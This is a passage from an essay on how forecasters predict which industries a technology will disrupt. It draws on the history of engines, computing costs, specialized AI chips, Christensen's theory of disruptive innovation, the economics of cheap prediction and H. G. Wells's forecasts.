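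That later essay also begins with an example that should have made Norman doubt his forecast that the future lay in specialized devices. He writes that the office copier had become "a general purpose document device". Once such machines were on a network, he saw no difference between those that scanned, copied, printed or faxed.

Motors ended up in separate appliances while gadgets merged into one device, mostly because the gadgets had more in common. An egg beater and a fan could share a motor but little else. Sharing it meant changing the attachment each time and doing only one job at once, so when motors became cheap, it was easier to put one in each appliance. A voice recorder, a calendar and a music player can share a processor, a screen, a battery and a case, and most of the remaining difference between them is software. Combining them saves money and pocket space, and switching from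 one to another takes a second.

This suggests that devices that mainly handle information tend to merge into a general one, while devices that heat, wash or move things tend to stay separate and get their own chip. An information device can also stay separate if it needs an unusual part. Two electronic book-readers were already on the American market in 1998, according to Times Higher Education's *Science of the appliance*. People can now read books on their phones, but many still buy a separate reader for its larger screen, which is easier on the eyes.

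Norman understood what people disliked about the PC, and he correctly predicted that they would want simple tools for single jobs. A phone app that shows the weather is closer to his fuel display than to a word processor with a thousand commands. But he assumed that each tool would need its own device. That was true of motors, and someone who knew only their history would have had no reason to doubt it.

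### How fast computing became cheaper

Both outcomes depended on very cheap processors, which let manufacturers put a chip in a thermostat and make a phone powerful enough to replace a dozen gadgets. Engines also became better and cheaper, but much more slowly.

Nordhaus estimated the cost of computing from 1850 to 2006. His unit is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as that person. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with one of its adding machines could add a column of figures six times as fast as a clerk without one. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four contests out of five.

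Until about 1944, computing improved by only about 3 per cent a year. The trend changed abruptly when machines began to switch from moving parts to electronics. This table shows how quickly the cost of computing fell afterwards, adjusted for inflation. Nordhaus's logarithmic rates have been converted to ordinary percentages.

| Period | Average fall in the cost of computing per year |
|---|---|
| 1940s to 1950s | 32% |
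| 1950s to 1960s | 35% |
| 1960s to 1970s | 27% |
| 1970s to 1980s | 25% |
| 1980s to 1990s | 52% |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 45% |

From 1850 to 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Wages rose over the same period, so the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 73 trillion relative to the cost of an hour's work.

For engines, the nearest equivalent is weight per horsepower, which was about 1,000 pounds for most engines in 1885. The Wright R-3350, which powered the B-29 bomber in the Second World War, produced 2,200 horsepower and weighed about 2,700 pounds, or 1.2 pounds per horsepower. That is about an 800-fold improvement in sixty years, or 12 per cent a year. This overstates the progress, because nobody had tried to make workshop engines light. Measured from Daimler's much lighter engine of 1885, the improvement is about 80-fold, or a little less than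 8 per cent a year.

Over a similar length of time, from the 1940s to the early 2000s, the cost of computing fell by a factor of almost 190 billion, according to Nordhaus's figures. The comparison is loose because it sets weight against cost, but the gap would still be enormous if the engine figure were a thousand times too low.

Engines also had much less room to improve. Lenoir's engine converted about 5 per cent of its fuel's energy into work. Since no engine can convert more than 100 per cent, later ones could be at most twenty times as efficient, and real ones fall well short of that. Computing has physical limits too, but they are much further away. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that computers could in theory become a hundred billion times more efficient at using electricity.

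Users did not get seven trillion times as much benefit from computing. Nordhaus measured how fast hardware completes standard tasks and left out software, which, as David noted, grew to use much of the extra speed. Norman reports a half-joking law from Nathan Myhrvold, a senior Microsoft executive, that software is a gas and expands to fill its container. Nordhaus also had no way to weight the tasks by their economic importance. His series is good evidence that the basic operation became cheap enough to try almost anywhere, but it does not measure how much people gained by trying it.

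### The return of specialized chips

Rapid improvement also discouraged computer makers from specializing. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) attributes the generality of today's computers partly to technical breakthroughs by people such as Turing, and partly to an economic cycle in which better products enlarged the market and a larger market led to better products. Although Turing's result will always hold, the cycle can stop, and Thompson and Spanuth think it has begun to.

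Thompson and Spanuth (2019) explain the reasoning in an earlier research brief with the same title. A specialized chip does fewer things than an ordinary processor but does them better. It is also expensive, because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. Whether it is worth buying depends on how long ordinary processors take to catch up. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10 per cent a year after 2008.

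Suppose a specialized chip gives ten times the performance for the money on a certain job. Ordinary processors catch up in about six years if they improve by 48 per cent a year, but take 24 years if they improve by 10 per cent. The same chip could therefore have been a poor investment in 2002 and an excellent one in 2010.

Not every job can take advantage of specialized chips. They work best for calculations that can be split into many parts and done at the same time, follow a steady pattern, seldom need to fetch data from memory, and need few digits of precision. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, meets all these conditions and has plenty of users to pay for the chip's design. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to divide into a "fast lane" for jobs like this and a "slow lane" for everything else.

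The slow lane could then become even slower. Each group of users that leaves takes away some of the money that would have paid for the next generation of ordinary processors. This is Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model in reverse. In the earlier example, losing the third user would cut the quality of the technology from 0.46 to 0.29, even though the two remaining users had done nothing differently. The high cost of chip factories, about $7 billion each when Thompson and Spanuth were writing, makes the problem worse. Of the 25 companies that made the most advanced chips at the start of the century, only three were still investing enough to keep up.

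*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) provides a good test because it extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and separately covers graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use. The figures below are converted from the paper's logarithmic rates.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost, ordinary processors | Yearly fall in cost, graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | no figures |
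| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% |

The two lanes clearly separated, but later than Thompson and Spanuth thought. They used official price statistics, which often miss improvements in quality. Coyle and Hampton measured performance directly and found that ordinary processors were still getting cheaper fairly quickly until about 2015.

The 3 per cent is also an average of four measures that gave quite different results. For jobs that a computer can divide among several processor cores, the cost of computing still fell by 9 to 11 per cent a year after 2015. It rose on one of the other measures, perhaps because AI and similar work had increased demand for that kind of computing. All four measures come mainly from powerful servers, so they may not be a good guide to home computers.

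Overall progress in computing depends on how much of it is done on graphics processors, and Coyle and Hampton had no good figures for that share. If graphics processors provided only 5 per cent of computing by 2022, the overall cost of computing fell by about 4 per cent a year after 2015. If they provided half, it fell by about 17 per cent a year. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power was not holding productivity back in either case, and they place more of the blame on the difficulty firms have reorganizing around the technology.

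AI chips fit the first part of Thompson and Spanuth's argument very well. In 2025, companies trained and ran the leading AI models on Nvidia's graphics processors and on chips designed for machine learning, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Hardly anyone would have considered using ordinary processors for this work.

The second part, in which computing breaks up into separate areas that do little for one another, fits less well. Chipmakers designed graphics processors to draw images, mostly for games, but researchers began to use them widely for machine learning in about 2010. A chip that moves from games to AI looks more like Varian's early petrol engine than a modern aircraft engine.

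Software can still move from one kind of chip to another. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used all three kinds. Moving a model takes a lot of engineering, because each kind of chip needs its own carefully tuned code, but nobody has to invent the model again. Engineers who adapted the diesel engine from ships to cars could reuse much less.

People can sometimes make a job suitable for specialized chips by finding a different way to do it, though Thompson and Spanuth treated that suitability as more or less fixed. Weather forecasting traditionally means solving the equations of the atmosphere on large numbers of ordinary processors. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began to run an AI model alongside its conventional one. It learns from past weather and runs on graphics processors.

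Thompson and Spanuth also calculated that, on existing trends, there would be enough money for only one maker of the most advanced chips at some point between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as proof that the trends could not continue, not as a forecast. In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's most advanced chips, but Samsung and Intel were still competing with it. By then, spending on AI chips was helping to pay for TSMC's new factories, which also make ordinary processors for phones and PCs. Thompson and Spanuth's argument makes little allowance for specialized chips benefiting general-purpose ones in this way.

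AI chips specialize in one kind of arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers. But a language model running on them can translate a letter, explain a tax form or write a computer program without separate software for each task. Makers of graphics processors had as little reason to expect this as early engine builders had to expect the aeroplane.

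## Two ways to predict where disruption will happen

If even the makers of a technology often cannot say what people will use it for, forecasters need another way to predict who will lose by it. The comparison with the car suggests a product method, which starts from something people already buy, and the comparison with the engine suggests a general-purpose method, which starts from an operation that is getting cheaper.

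### The product method

A forecaster who uses the product method works through three questions:

1. What will the new product replace?
2. Who sells that now?
3. When will the new product be good enough for their customers?

The answers predict disruption only if two premises hold. First, the new product must do the same job as the old one, so that customers who buy it stop buying the old one. Second, the firms that sell the old product must be unable to switch to the new one. The second premise is easy to forget, but a product can disappear while the firms that made it survive.

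Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation is mostly about when established firms fail to switch to a new technology. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he calls a technology "sustaining" if it improves a product in ways the main customers already value, however radical the engineering. A disruptive technology is worse by those customers' standards, at least at first, but it is usually cheaper, smaller or simpler, which appeals to a few customers elsewhere. A well-run firm has good reasons to ignore it, since the profits are thin and its best customers don't want it. But if the technology improves faster than those customers' needs grow, it eventually becomes good enough for them too, and by then newer firms know how to make it.

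Christensen worked this out from the history of disk drives. In the late 1970s, mainframe makers bought drives with 14-inch disks. Several new firms then brought out 8-inch drives, which stored 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes and had no use for them. But the 14-inch drives were too big and expensive for minicomputers, which stood beside a desk, so minicomputer makers bought the 8-inch drives and paid more per megabyte for them. The amount of storage in a typical minicomputer grew by about 25 per cent a year, while the makers of 8-inch drives increased capacity by more than 40 per cent a year. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives were good enough for smaller mainframes. Two-thirds of the firms that made 14-inch drives never offered an 8-inch one, and the rest were about two years late. Eventually all the makers of 14-inch drives left the industry.

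Established firms had the skill to build 8-inch drives, which consisted mostly of standard parts. They also led the industry in much harder projects, such as a new kind of read-write head on which IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million. The difficulty of a technology is therefore a poor guide to whether established firms will survive it.

Smaller drives did not always threaten established firms. Prairietek, a new firm, announced a 2.5-inch drive in 1989. Conner Peripherals, which already sold 3.5-inch drives to laptop makers, followed in early 1990 and had 95 per cent of the market by the end of the year. Conner's customers were starting to make notebook computers and wanted a smaller, lighter drive, so this time the established firm had good reason to make one. To predict whether a smaller drive will threaten established firms, a forecaster has to know what those firms' customers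 want.

### Petrol engines and hydraulics in excavators

Christensen's other main history, of mechanical excavators, includes the arrival of the internal combustion engine. In a steam shovel, a central boiler fed several small steam engines, which moved the bucket by pulling on cables. In the 1920s American manufacturers replaced the steam engines with a single petrol engine and a new system of gears, clutches, drums and brakes. The redesign was radical, but it let contractors move earth faster, more reliably and at lower cost, as they already wanted to, and most of the established firms survived it.

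The second big change began after the Second World War. Most shovels already had diesel engines and kept them, but a new type of machine moved its bucket with hydraulics (fluid under pressure) instead of cables. This time most of the established firms failed.

| Change | Established makers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steam to petrol, 1920s | The 25 largest steam-shovel makers | 23 survived |
| Steam to petrol, 1920s | The 7 smallest | 1 survived |
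| Cables to hydraulics, late 1940s to 1970s | About 30 makers of cable shovels | 4 became lasting makers of hydraulic excavators |

Christensen suspects that the smallest steam-shovel makers lacked the money for the redesign. In the later change, a few more cable firms survived by retreating into huge machines for strip mining and dredging.

The British company J. C. Bamford built the first hydraulic excavator in 1947. Early models could lift only a quarter of a cubic yard and reach about six feet, so they could not compete with cable shovels. Their makers sold them as attachments for small tractors, and builders used them to dig the narrow trenches between a new house and the pipes in the street. Labourers had dug these by hand, because the job was too small to justify bringing in a cable shovel.

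Bucyrus Erie, the leading maker of cable shovels, anticipated the shift to hydraulics and bought a small hydraulics company in 1950. But it tried to sell the technology to its existing customers. They needed more reach and a bigger bucket, so its engineers added a cable to lift the shovel. The resulting machine, the Hydrohoe, was on the market for over a decade but never sold well.

The firms that failed therefore did so because of a new way to move the bucket, not because of a new engine. In 1920, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that petrol engines would spread to excavators, but would have been wrong to expect the leading firms to fall. After 1945, a forecaster who watched only for a new engine would have missed the change that ruined them.

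In other industries a new engine did ruin established firms. According to Christensen, no maker of sailing ships survived the change to steam. Early steamers were useful on rivers because they could move without wind, but ocean shipping companies could not use them until about the end of the nineteenth century. The shipbuilders who served those companies therefore had little reason to build them. The petrol engine must also have hurt harness makers as horses disappeared from towns. A steam-shovel maker could sell petrol shovels to the contractors it already served, but a harness maker could not sell a better harness to someone who had bought a car.

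### When will it be good enough?

*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, put 77 of Christensen's cases to experts. Even where a case fits the theory well, as with excavators, the date of disruption is hard to predict. The largest hydraulic bucket sizes in this table are Christensen's figures. The other column is calculated from his statement that sewer contractors used buckets of about 1 cubic yard in 1945 and that the average grew by about 4 per cent a year.

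| Year | Largest hydraulic bucket (cubic yards) | Average bucket that sewer contractors used (cubic yards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1960 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1965 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1974 | 10 | 3.1 |

Someone who projected the trends of 1955 to 1960 forward would have expected hydraulics to catch up in about 2030. It caught up in about 1966, because progress suddenly became much faster. The established firms' accounts would not have helped anyone predict this either, because Bucyrus Erie and Northwest Engineering, the two largest makers of cable shovels, earned record profits until that year.

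Hydraulic excavators also didn't need to be better than cable shovels at lifting, and they never were. Once both could lift enough, contractors chose hydraulic machines because they broke down less often and because a cable that snapped above a heavy bucket could kill someone. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much performance customers can use, which may be less than they say they want.

### The general-purpose method

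The general-purpose method takes four questions:

1. What function is becoming cheap?
2. Which industries spend most on it, or are held back for lack of it?
3. What else would those industries have to change?
4. What new uses become possible?

The main premise is that many industries need the same function, or could use it if it cost less. The forecaster also has to assume that firms in each industry can fit the function into their work.

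The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use this method for AI. They argue that the function AI makes cheap is prediction, meaning filling in missing information from the information one has. A bank that decides whether a card payment is fraudulent is predicting in this sense. In Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), they compare cheap prediction with the cheap arithmetic that came with semiconductors. Accounting and data analysis already depended on arithmetic, so they became much cheaper. People also began to use arithmetic for problems that had never seemed to involve any. Photography, for example, once relied on chemistry, but a digital camera records a picture as numbers.

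Agrawal expects cheap prediction to raise the value of whatever people use with it. In IRI's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Jim Euchner, he gives human judgement as the main example. A machine may predict how likely a treatment is to work, but someone still has to decide whether the chance is worth the side effects. A forecaster who uses the general-purpose method can therefore look for people who will gain, whereas one who uses the product method will find mainly rivals and victims.

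### A worked example

The usual way to start on the second question is to look at what each industry spends on the function. Suppose its price falls by 90 per cent. One industry spends 30 per cent of its costs on the function and another spends 5 per cent. If each goes on buying the same amount, its saving is the share of costs multiplied by the fall in price:

| | Heavy user | Light user |
|---|---|---|
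| Total costs before | $100 | $100 |
| Spending on the function before | $30 | $5 |
| Spending on the function after | $3 | $0.50 |
| Total costs after | $73 | $95.50 |
| Saving | 27% | 4.5% |

The calculation is a reason to look first at the heavy user, and exposure scores for AI are based on similar reasoning about jobs and tasks. But a large saving does not necessarily disrupt an industry. If every firm in the industry saves 27 per cent, competition will probably force them to pass most of the saving on to customers, and the same firms may stay in the lead.

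The people the industry used to pay the $30 are in more danger. If they were clerks who did sums by hand, they lose the $27 that the industry saves. For a bureau that sells calculations to other firms, a computer is a rival product. The forecaster then has to return to the product method and ask what the new product replaces and who sells that now.

Spending is also a poor guide to which industries are held back. Pullman's brass works delayed much of the company, and no one could have seen that from its cost. A firm may also spend little on prediction because the predictions it can buy aren't accurate enough to be useful. Outlook Business' *Cheap Prediction*, an extract from the three economists' book *Prediction Machines*, points out that small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal when mistakes have serious consequences. Improving accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent removes a third of the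 mistakes, while the smaller gain from 98 to 99.9 per cent removes nineteen-twentieths of them.

The opposite problem is that something else may be holding an industry back. The notes to a podcast, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, mention that even very powerful AI may run into bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy. For example, a hospital that gets diagnoses faster will not treat more patients if it has no free beds.

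Complementary investment, the subject of the third question, affects which firms will gain as well as how long they will wait. In the IRI conversation, Agrawal distinguishes between point solutions, in which AI replaces an existing tool, and system-level solutions, in which a firm or industry redesigns how it works. He gives Uber as an example of a redesign. A point solution is rather like the petrol engine in a shovel, since the established firm can adopt it and keep serving the same customers. We should expect leadership to change more often where the gains depend on a redesign, because established firms have more to undo.

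### Products that do not exist yet

The cost-share calculation leaves out new products. Suppose a device would need $900 worth of the function and $100 worth of everything else, and customers would pay $300 for it. At the old price it would cost $1,000 to make, so nobody makes it. If the price of the function falls by 90 per cent, the function costs $90 and the whole device costs $190, which leaves a profit of $110.

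This industry did not exist before the price fell, so it spent nothing on the function. A forecaster who ranked industries by their spending on the function would have left it out, even though cheap supply of the function later created it. A list of industries that bought engines in 1880 would likewise have omitted aviation, which did not exist yet. Existing industries can also spend nothing on a function for a particular use. Car makers, for example, spent nothing on binary logic for mixing fuel while they still relied on carburettors.

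Even where the spending is visible, it can understate the change, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out for electric motors. The change in the example could therefore be larger than 27 per cent.

A forecaster can look for new uses of the function by redescribing tasks that nobody associates with it. In *The Economics of AI*, a Technology Policy Institute interview, Agrawal uses driving and translation as examples. A program can translate by predicting which words a human translator would choose, though translation had looked like a matter of applying grammar rules. Redescribing tasks this way is worth trying, but it produces a list of possibilities, not a forecast. Almost any task can be loosely described as a prediction, and the description doesn't specify how accurate the prediction has to be or what customers would pay for it.

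### What does computing replace?

We can also ask the product method's first question about computing as a whole. Venkatesh Rao did so in a 2013 Ribbonfarm blog post, *The Mother of All Disruptions*, and concluded that computing disrupts language. Rao divides technologies into hard and soft. A soft technology can do nothing to the physical world by itself, but people can put it into many physical forms. Language works equally well carved on rock or written on paper, and software can sit on a magnetic disk or a punched card. Rao argues that only a soft technology can disrupt another soft one. He could think of only two truly distinct soft technologies, language and computing, which leaves language as the only thing for computing to disrupt.

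Rao fits this into Christensen's pattern. Poets, lawyers and scholars push language to become more complex, but it remains clumsy for simple jobs such as recording a payment. Humans are the well-served customers, while machines and organizations are neglected because for 150 years after the industrial revolution they had to rely on human language and on people to translate for them. When Rao was writing, computing could handle only the simpler uses of language, but it handled those much better. Rao expected machines to start trading on their own account. For example, a vending machine might own itself, sell someone a can of Coke and order more from the manufacturer.

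In the comments, Nick Carr asked why software code should not count as language too, since Rao had already included mathematics. Rao answered that source code is a hybrid that people can read, and that computing in its native form is machine code. Peter Reiner objected that people were using more language since computers arrived, not less, and that computing had disrupted many different things. Rao replied that a technology can still be spreading in some places while something else displaces it in others, as has happened with paper.

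Reiner's objection is the stronger one, and Rao's reply doesn't really answer it, because people who own computers also write a great deal. The division between hard and soft is also a problem, because digital watches took business from mechanical ones and car makers replaced carburettors with electronics. Rao could say that in these cases one piece of hardware replaced another, but a watchmaker in the 1970s still needed to know about the change.

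The second question, who sells the old product now, is a bigger problem. No firm sells language. Clerks, translators, lawyers and journalists sell skill in using it, but so do most office workers, so Rao's answer hardly narrows down where disruption will happen. His most useful suggestion is that computers would first take over simple, routine messages within and between organizations. He reached it with the general-purpose method, by describing an operation and asking who needed it done cheaply.

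The product method can still work well for particular uses of computing. For example, a forecaster can easily see that word processors replace typewriters and identify the companies that sold typewriters. But computing as a whole has no single predecessor, so a forecaster who insists on finding one will end up with something as broad as language.

### What inventors can know about later uses

Both methods work poorly for products that do not exist yet. One of Christensen's principles is that nobody can analyse a market that doesn't exist, and he advises managers to assume that forecasts of them are wrong. The first makers of 5.25-inch drives, for example, discovered the desktop computer market by selling to anyone who would buy.

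Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, explains why this knowledge is scarce. Inventors usually know what they can build, but they often do not know what people in other industries need, or what those people could invent if they had the right component. Bresnahan calls knowledge of these needs and possible inventions "entrepreneurial". Each piece of it may exist somewhere, but no one person has all the pieces.

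The economist Benjamin Jones gives a simple version of Bresnahan's model. Jones (2012), in *Comment on "Generality, Recombination, and Reuse"*, writes the expected profit from an invention as

V(A) − r + V(A,B) × λ × K

Here V(A) is what invention A earns on its own, and r is the cost of developing it. V(A,B) is the extra value from combining A with another invention, B. The inventor receives a share λ of that extra value, and K is the probability that the inventor sees the opportunity.

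Suppose an invention costs $10 million to develop and would earn $6 million on its own. Combined with B, it would create another $20 million, and the inventor would get half of that. The expected profit in millions is 6 − 10 + 20 × 0.5 × K, or 10K − 4, so the inventor goes ahead only if K is above 0.4. A stronger patent that gave the inventor the whole $20 million would lower the threshold to 0.2. But if the inventor has no idea that B is possible, K is zero, and the expected loss is $4 million however strong the patent is. Merging with the inventor of B doesn't help either, as Jones notes, because nobody knows which firm to merge with.

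General-purpose technologies can still get started if they have one narrow use that pays for itself. If the same invention earned $12 million on its own, its inventor would go ahead without knowing about B. Once it is on sale, other people can see it and find uses for it. Bresnahan calls it "inversion" when a less valuable use comes first and leads to more valuable ones.

The electronic computer is his main example. Scientists and engineers built the early machines for calculations such as artillery tables, often with military money. They knew what they wanted to calculate and how to build a machine to do it. IBM already sold equipment for business records in the 1930s, but it put most of its research into mechanical and electromechanical devices. It combined electronic computers with its knowledge of its customers only after others had built the machines, and it then came to dominate business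 computing. Many people had forecast that computers would be useful for everything, but their forecasts were too vague for a firm to use in deciding what to build.

Personal computers followed a similar path. A 1978 article on the Apple II listed teaching, games, home budgets and charts of the Dow Jones average among its uses. It said the computer would also be able to monitor heating and burglar alarms once extra components became available. The screen was only 40 characters wide, which was fine for games but awkward for office work. Other people then invented the spreadsheet and the word processor, which made the personal computer a business machine. Michael Shrayer, who wrote the first word processor for these computers, only wanted to print manuals for his other software.

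Seeing the general opportunity isn't enough. By 1983 American banks were already working on home banking, which they expected to be part of a larger package of online services. Banks, publishers and technology firms spent heavily on such services over the next dozen years without creating a mass market. In an April 1995 email, Bill Gates described one advantage of the internet over Microsoft's own closed network. FedEx had put up a parcel-tracking page on the internet, but on Microsoft's network it would have had to negotiate first. The designers of an open network didn't need to foresee parcel tracking, because FedEx could add it without asking them.

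Bresnahan's examples are all from computing, and he chose several because he expected this kind of knowledge to be scarce there. He also describes makers who foresaw the uses quite well. Engineers designed minicomputers and sold them mostly to scientists and other engineers, whose problems they understood. This suggests that forecasts of new uses deserve much more trust when the makers and users do similar work than when chip designers and bankers are guessing about each other's fields.

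A forecaster could interview both sides to bring them together, but Bresnahan warns that even detailed conversations in good faith can fail, because each side has to imagine an invention that depends on another imagined one. In *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use* (2010), an early draft of the chapter, Bresnahan adds that such combinations need not be rare. They are hard to predict because different people hold the necessary knowledge.

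Predicting where disruption will happen is easier once there is a product to look at, even one with a narrow purpose. In the late 1970s, a forecaster could have learned more about the future of personal computers from the programs people bought for them than from the companies that made them.

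## How the predictions have turned out

A forecast of disruption can be about which industries will change, how much, how soon, or who will gain. Forecasters are often right about one of these and wrong about the others. Reuleaux correctly predicted which trades would buy small engines but not who would gain from them, and Norman expected chips to be built into everything but did not foresee the smartphone. A method that works for one kind of forecast may therefore fail for another.

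### Christensen's 77 cases

Christensen's theory is the best-known version of the product method. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh published a large test of it in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2015. They questioned at least one expert on each of 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. They did not mention disruptive innovation until the end. According to *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the work, 58 per cent of the experts were academics. The rest had written histories of the industries, analysed their finances or worked in them.

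| Part of the theory | Cases that fitted, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms were able to respond but failed to | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four parts | 7 |

Only seven cases, or 9 per cent, fitted all four parts of the theory. If the parts were unrelated, we would expect four or five cases to fit all of them by chance. Seven is not many more, so there is little sign that the parts tend to occur together.

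The weakest part is the claim that established firms give customers more than they need. An expert on the business of health care wondered what this would mean for surgery: "too little risk of death?" Computer animation replaced hand drawing because drawing cost too much, not because it had become too good. The local butchers displaced by large meatpackers in the 1880s had hardly changed their tools for decades. Historians credited the meatpackers' success partly to the railways and the savings from running very large plants.

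Christensen had responded to earlier statistical tests by arguing that their measures were too blunt and that detailed case histories supported the theory. King and Baatartogtokh therefore used case histories from his own books. *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), a post on the blog Digitopoly, points out that they read the theory very literally, which is a fair criticism of the headline figure. Only 17 cases showed improvements beyond what customers needed, so at most 17 could have fitted all four parts of the theory. But the part about exceeding customers' needs explains why they eventually accept a cheaper, worse product. Without it, a forecaster has much less basis for predicting when they will switch.

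In 2014 Christensen also complained that people misused the word "disruption" to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He was surely right, but the complaint doesn't apply to these 77 cases, because he and Raynor chose them.

Some forecasters only need to know whether established firms will lose, whatever the reason. The firms floundered in 62 per cent of the cases. In others the new product helped them, as credit scoring helped lenders, or served different customers. We should expect a high figure, because the theory's supporters picked these cases as examples. To judge the figure, we would also need to know how often leading firms flounder when no such product appears.

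Christensen's forecasts are a harder test, and King and Baatartogtokh describe two that failed. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging. Instead, the older methods improved, magnetic resonance imaging arrived, and ultrasound remained a specialized tool for uses such as prenatal care. Christensen and Joseph Bower also expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace the makers of 2.5-inch drives. When a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals disagreed, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against", but the larger drives went on to dominate. The small ones did sell for a while in music players such as the iPod, a use that a forecaster could easily have missed by asking which computer drives they would replace.

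King and Baatartogtokh also offer a simpler explanation for why newcomers so often win. In at least 30 per cent of the cases, a change such as the building of American highways after the Second World War had created so many opportunities that newcomers outnumbered established firms. If five established firms and 95 new ones each try one business model, and all have the same chance of finding the best, a newcomer will win 95 per cent of the time. Among roadside restaurants, Howard Johnson's and Dairy Queen survived, but McDonald's and Burger King became the biggest. It would have been reasonable to predict that a newcomer would win, but much harder to predict which one.

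### H. G. Wells on engines

The novelist H. G. Wells began *Anticipations*, his forecast of the twentieth century, with transport because he thought so much else depended on it. The book, first published in 1901, described engines that burned gas or petroleum as still experimental (Wells, 1902). Wells assumed that engineers would soon make a light, quiet and powerful one and asked what people would do with it, an approach close to the general-purpose method.

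| What Wells expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Large carrier companies with fleets of lorries | Right |
| Private cars that could travel 300 miles in a day | Right |
| Wide asphalt roads for motor traffic, with separate directions and bridges at junctions | Right about the design, but he expected thousands of miles by 1910, and Italy and Germany built the first networks in the 1920s and 1930s |
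| Railways that survive for a century, with coal and timber among their best business | Largely right |
| Moving platforms that carry people around cities at up to 28 miles an hour | Wrong |
| A successful aeroplane flight, very probably before 1950 | The Wright brothers flew in 1903 |
| Aircraft that matter greatly in war but little in transport | Right about war, wrong about transport |
| Submarines of little use in war | Wrong |

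He also expected bus companies to build the new roads for their own vehicles, and other motorists to use them later. Such roads did appear, but in most countries governments built and paid for most of them.

Wells's best predictions were about cities. He had once assumed, like many people, that London would keep growing at its old rate and pack its people into enormous tenements. He changed his mind when he considered why cities had stayed compact. People had to reach the centre and get home on the same day, and he thought few would travel more than an hour each way. The speed of travel therefore determined a city's radius, and the available land grew with the square of the speed.

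| Way of travelling | Radius of the city | Area |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 miles | 50 square miles |
| By horse | 8 miles | 201 square miles |
| At 30 miles an hour | 30 miles | 2,827 square miles |
| At 100 miles an hour | 100 miles | 31,416 square miles |

He wrote that by 2000 Londoners might be able to live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. He expected the spreading suburbs to have their own shops and doctors, and the roads between them to have restaurants and repair shops. Cities did spread, largely for the reason he gave. But very few commuters average 100 miles an hour from door to door, so he greatly overestimated how far most people could live from work. He also thought London, Berlin and St Petersburg would each pass twenty million people. Greater London has about nine million, though the wider area he had in mind has more than twenty million. Berlin and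 St Petersburg fell far short within any reasonable boundary.

The successful forecasts mostly concerned journeys that people and goods already made. Wells could see who wanted lorries because they were already delivering parcels in 1901. Existing demand doesn't fully explain the results, because he was wrong about moving platforms even though people wanted to cross cities faster and visitors to the Paris Exhibition of 1900 had ridden on one. He compared the platform with London's sulphurous steam trains, which electric trains replaced on the Inner Circle line in 1905. Christensen made a similar mistake about ultrasound by not allowing enough for improvements in its rivals.

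Wells was also inconsistent about how much to expect from engineers. He knew that motor cars were clumsy and smelly, but trusted their makers to fix this. He did not have the same trust in submarine builders. He pictured crews with headaches and nausea, breathing foul air and unable to see, and could not imagine a submarine doing anything but "suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He doubted that flying would ever matter much for transport, partly because unusual motions make people sick and giddy. If he had trusted engineers to solve these problems too, he would have taken submarines and flying more seriously.

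The forecast about submarines also failed because Wells did not connect two ideas in the same chapter. He argued that surface ships could not raid merchant shipping for long, because the telegraph would give away their position and the enemy would cut off their coal. He pictured submarines fighting warships, and did not consider what a raider could do if it was hard to find. In the First World War, German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships. Bresnahan's point that valuable uses often depend on combining inventions applies here to combining ideas.

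He was right about what aircraft would do in war but wrong about their design. He expected observers in the air to direct the guns below, and thought the side that lost command of the air would be fighting blind. But he imagined the fighting craft as a winged, gas-filled vessel with a steel ram. He also half-expected armoured fighting vehicles, but could picture only "wheels smashed by shells". The first tanks ran on tracks instead, which some farm tractors already had.

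### Software in hospitals and schools

In 2011 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that software was "eating the world". He predicted that start-ups would invade one established industry after another, and named health care and education as ready for disruption. His firm invested in Airbnb that year and in the taxi service Lyft two years later.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, the technology journalist Lee (2023) checked Andreessen's forecast twelve years later by listing successful internet start-ups founded since 2009. Many, such as Instagram and Zoom, had entered fields that technology companies already dominated. Payment firms such as Stripe had put a modern interface on ordinary financial services. The companies that best fit the forecast used software to sell something physical, such as taxi rides or office space, and most of them had struggled.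 Uber and Airbnb looked likely to last, but Airbnb had only a modest share of the lodging business.

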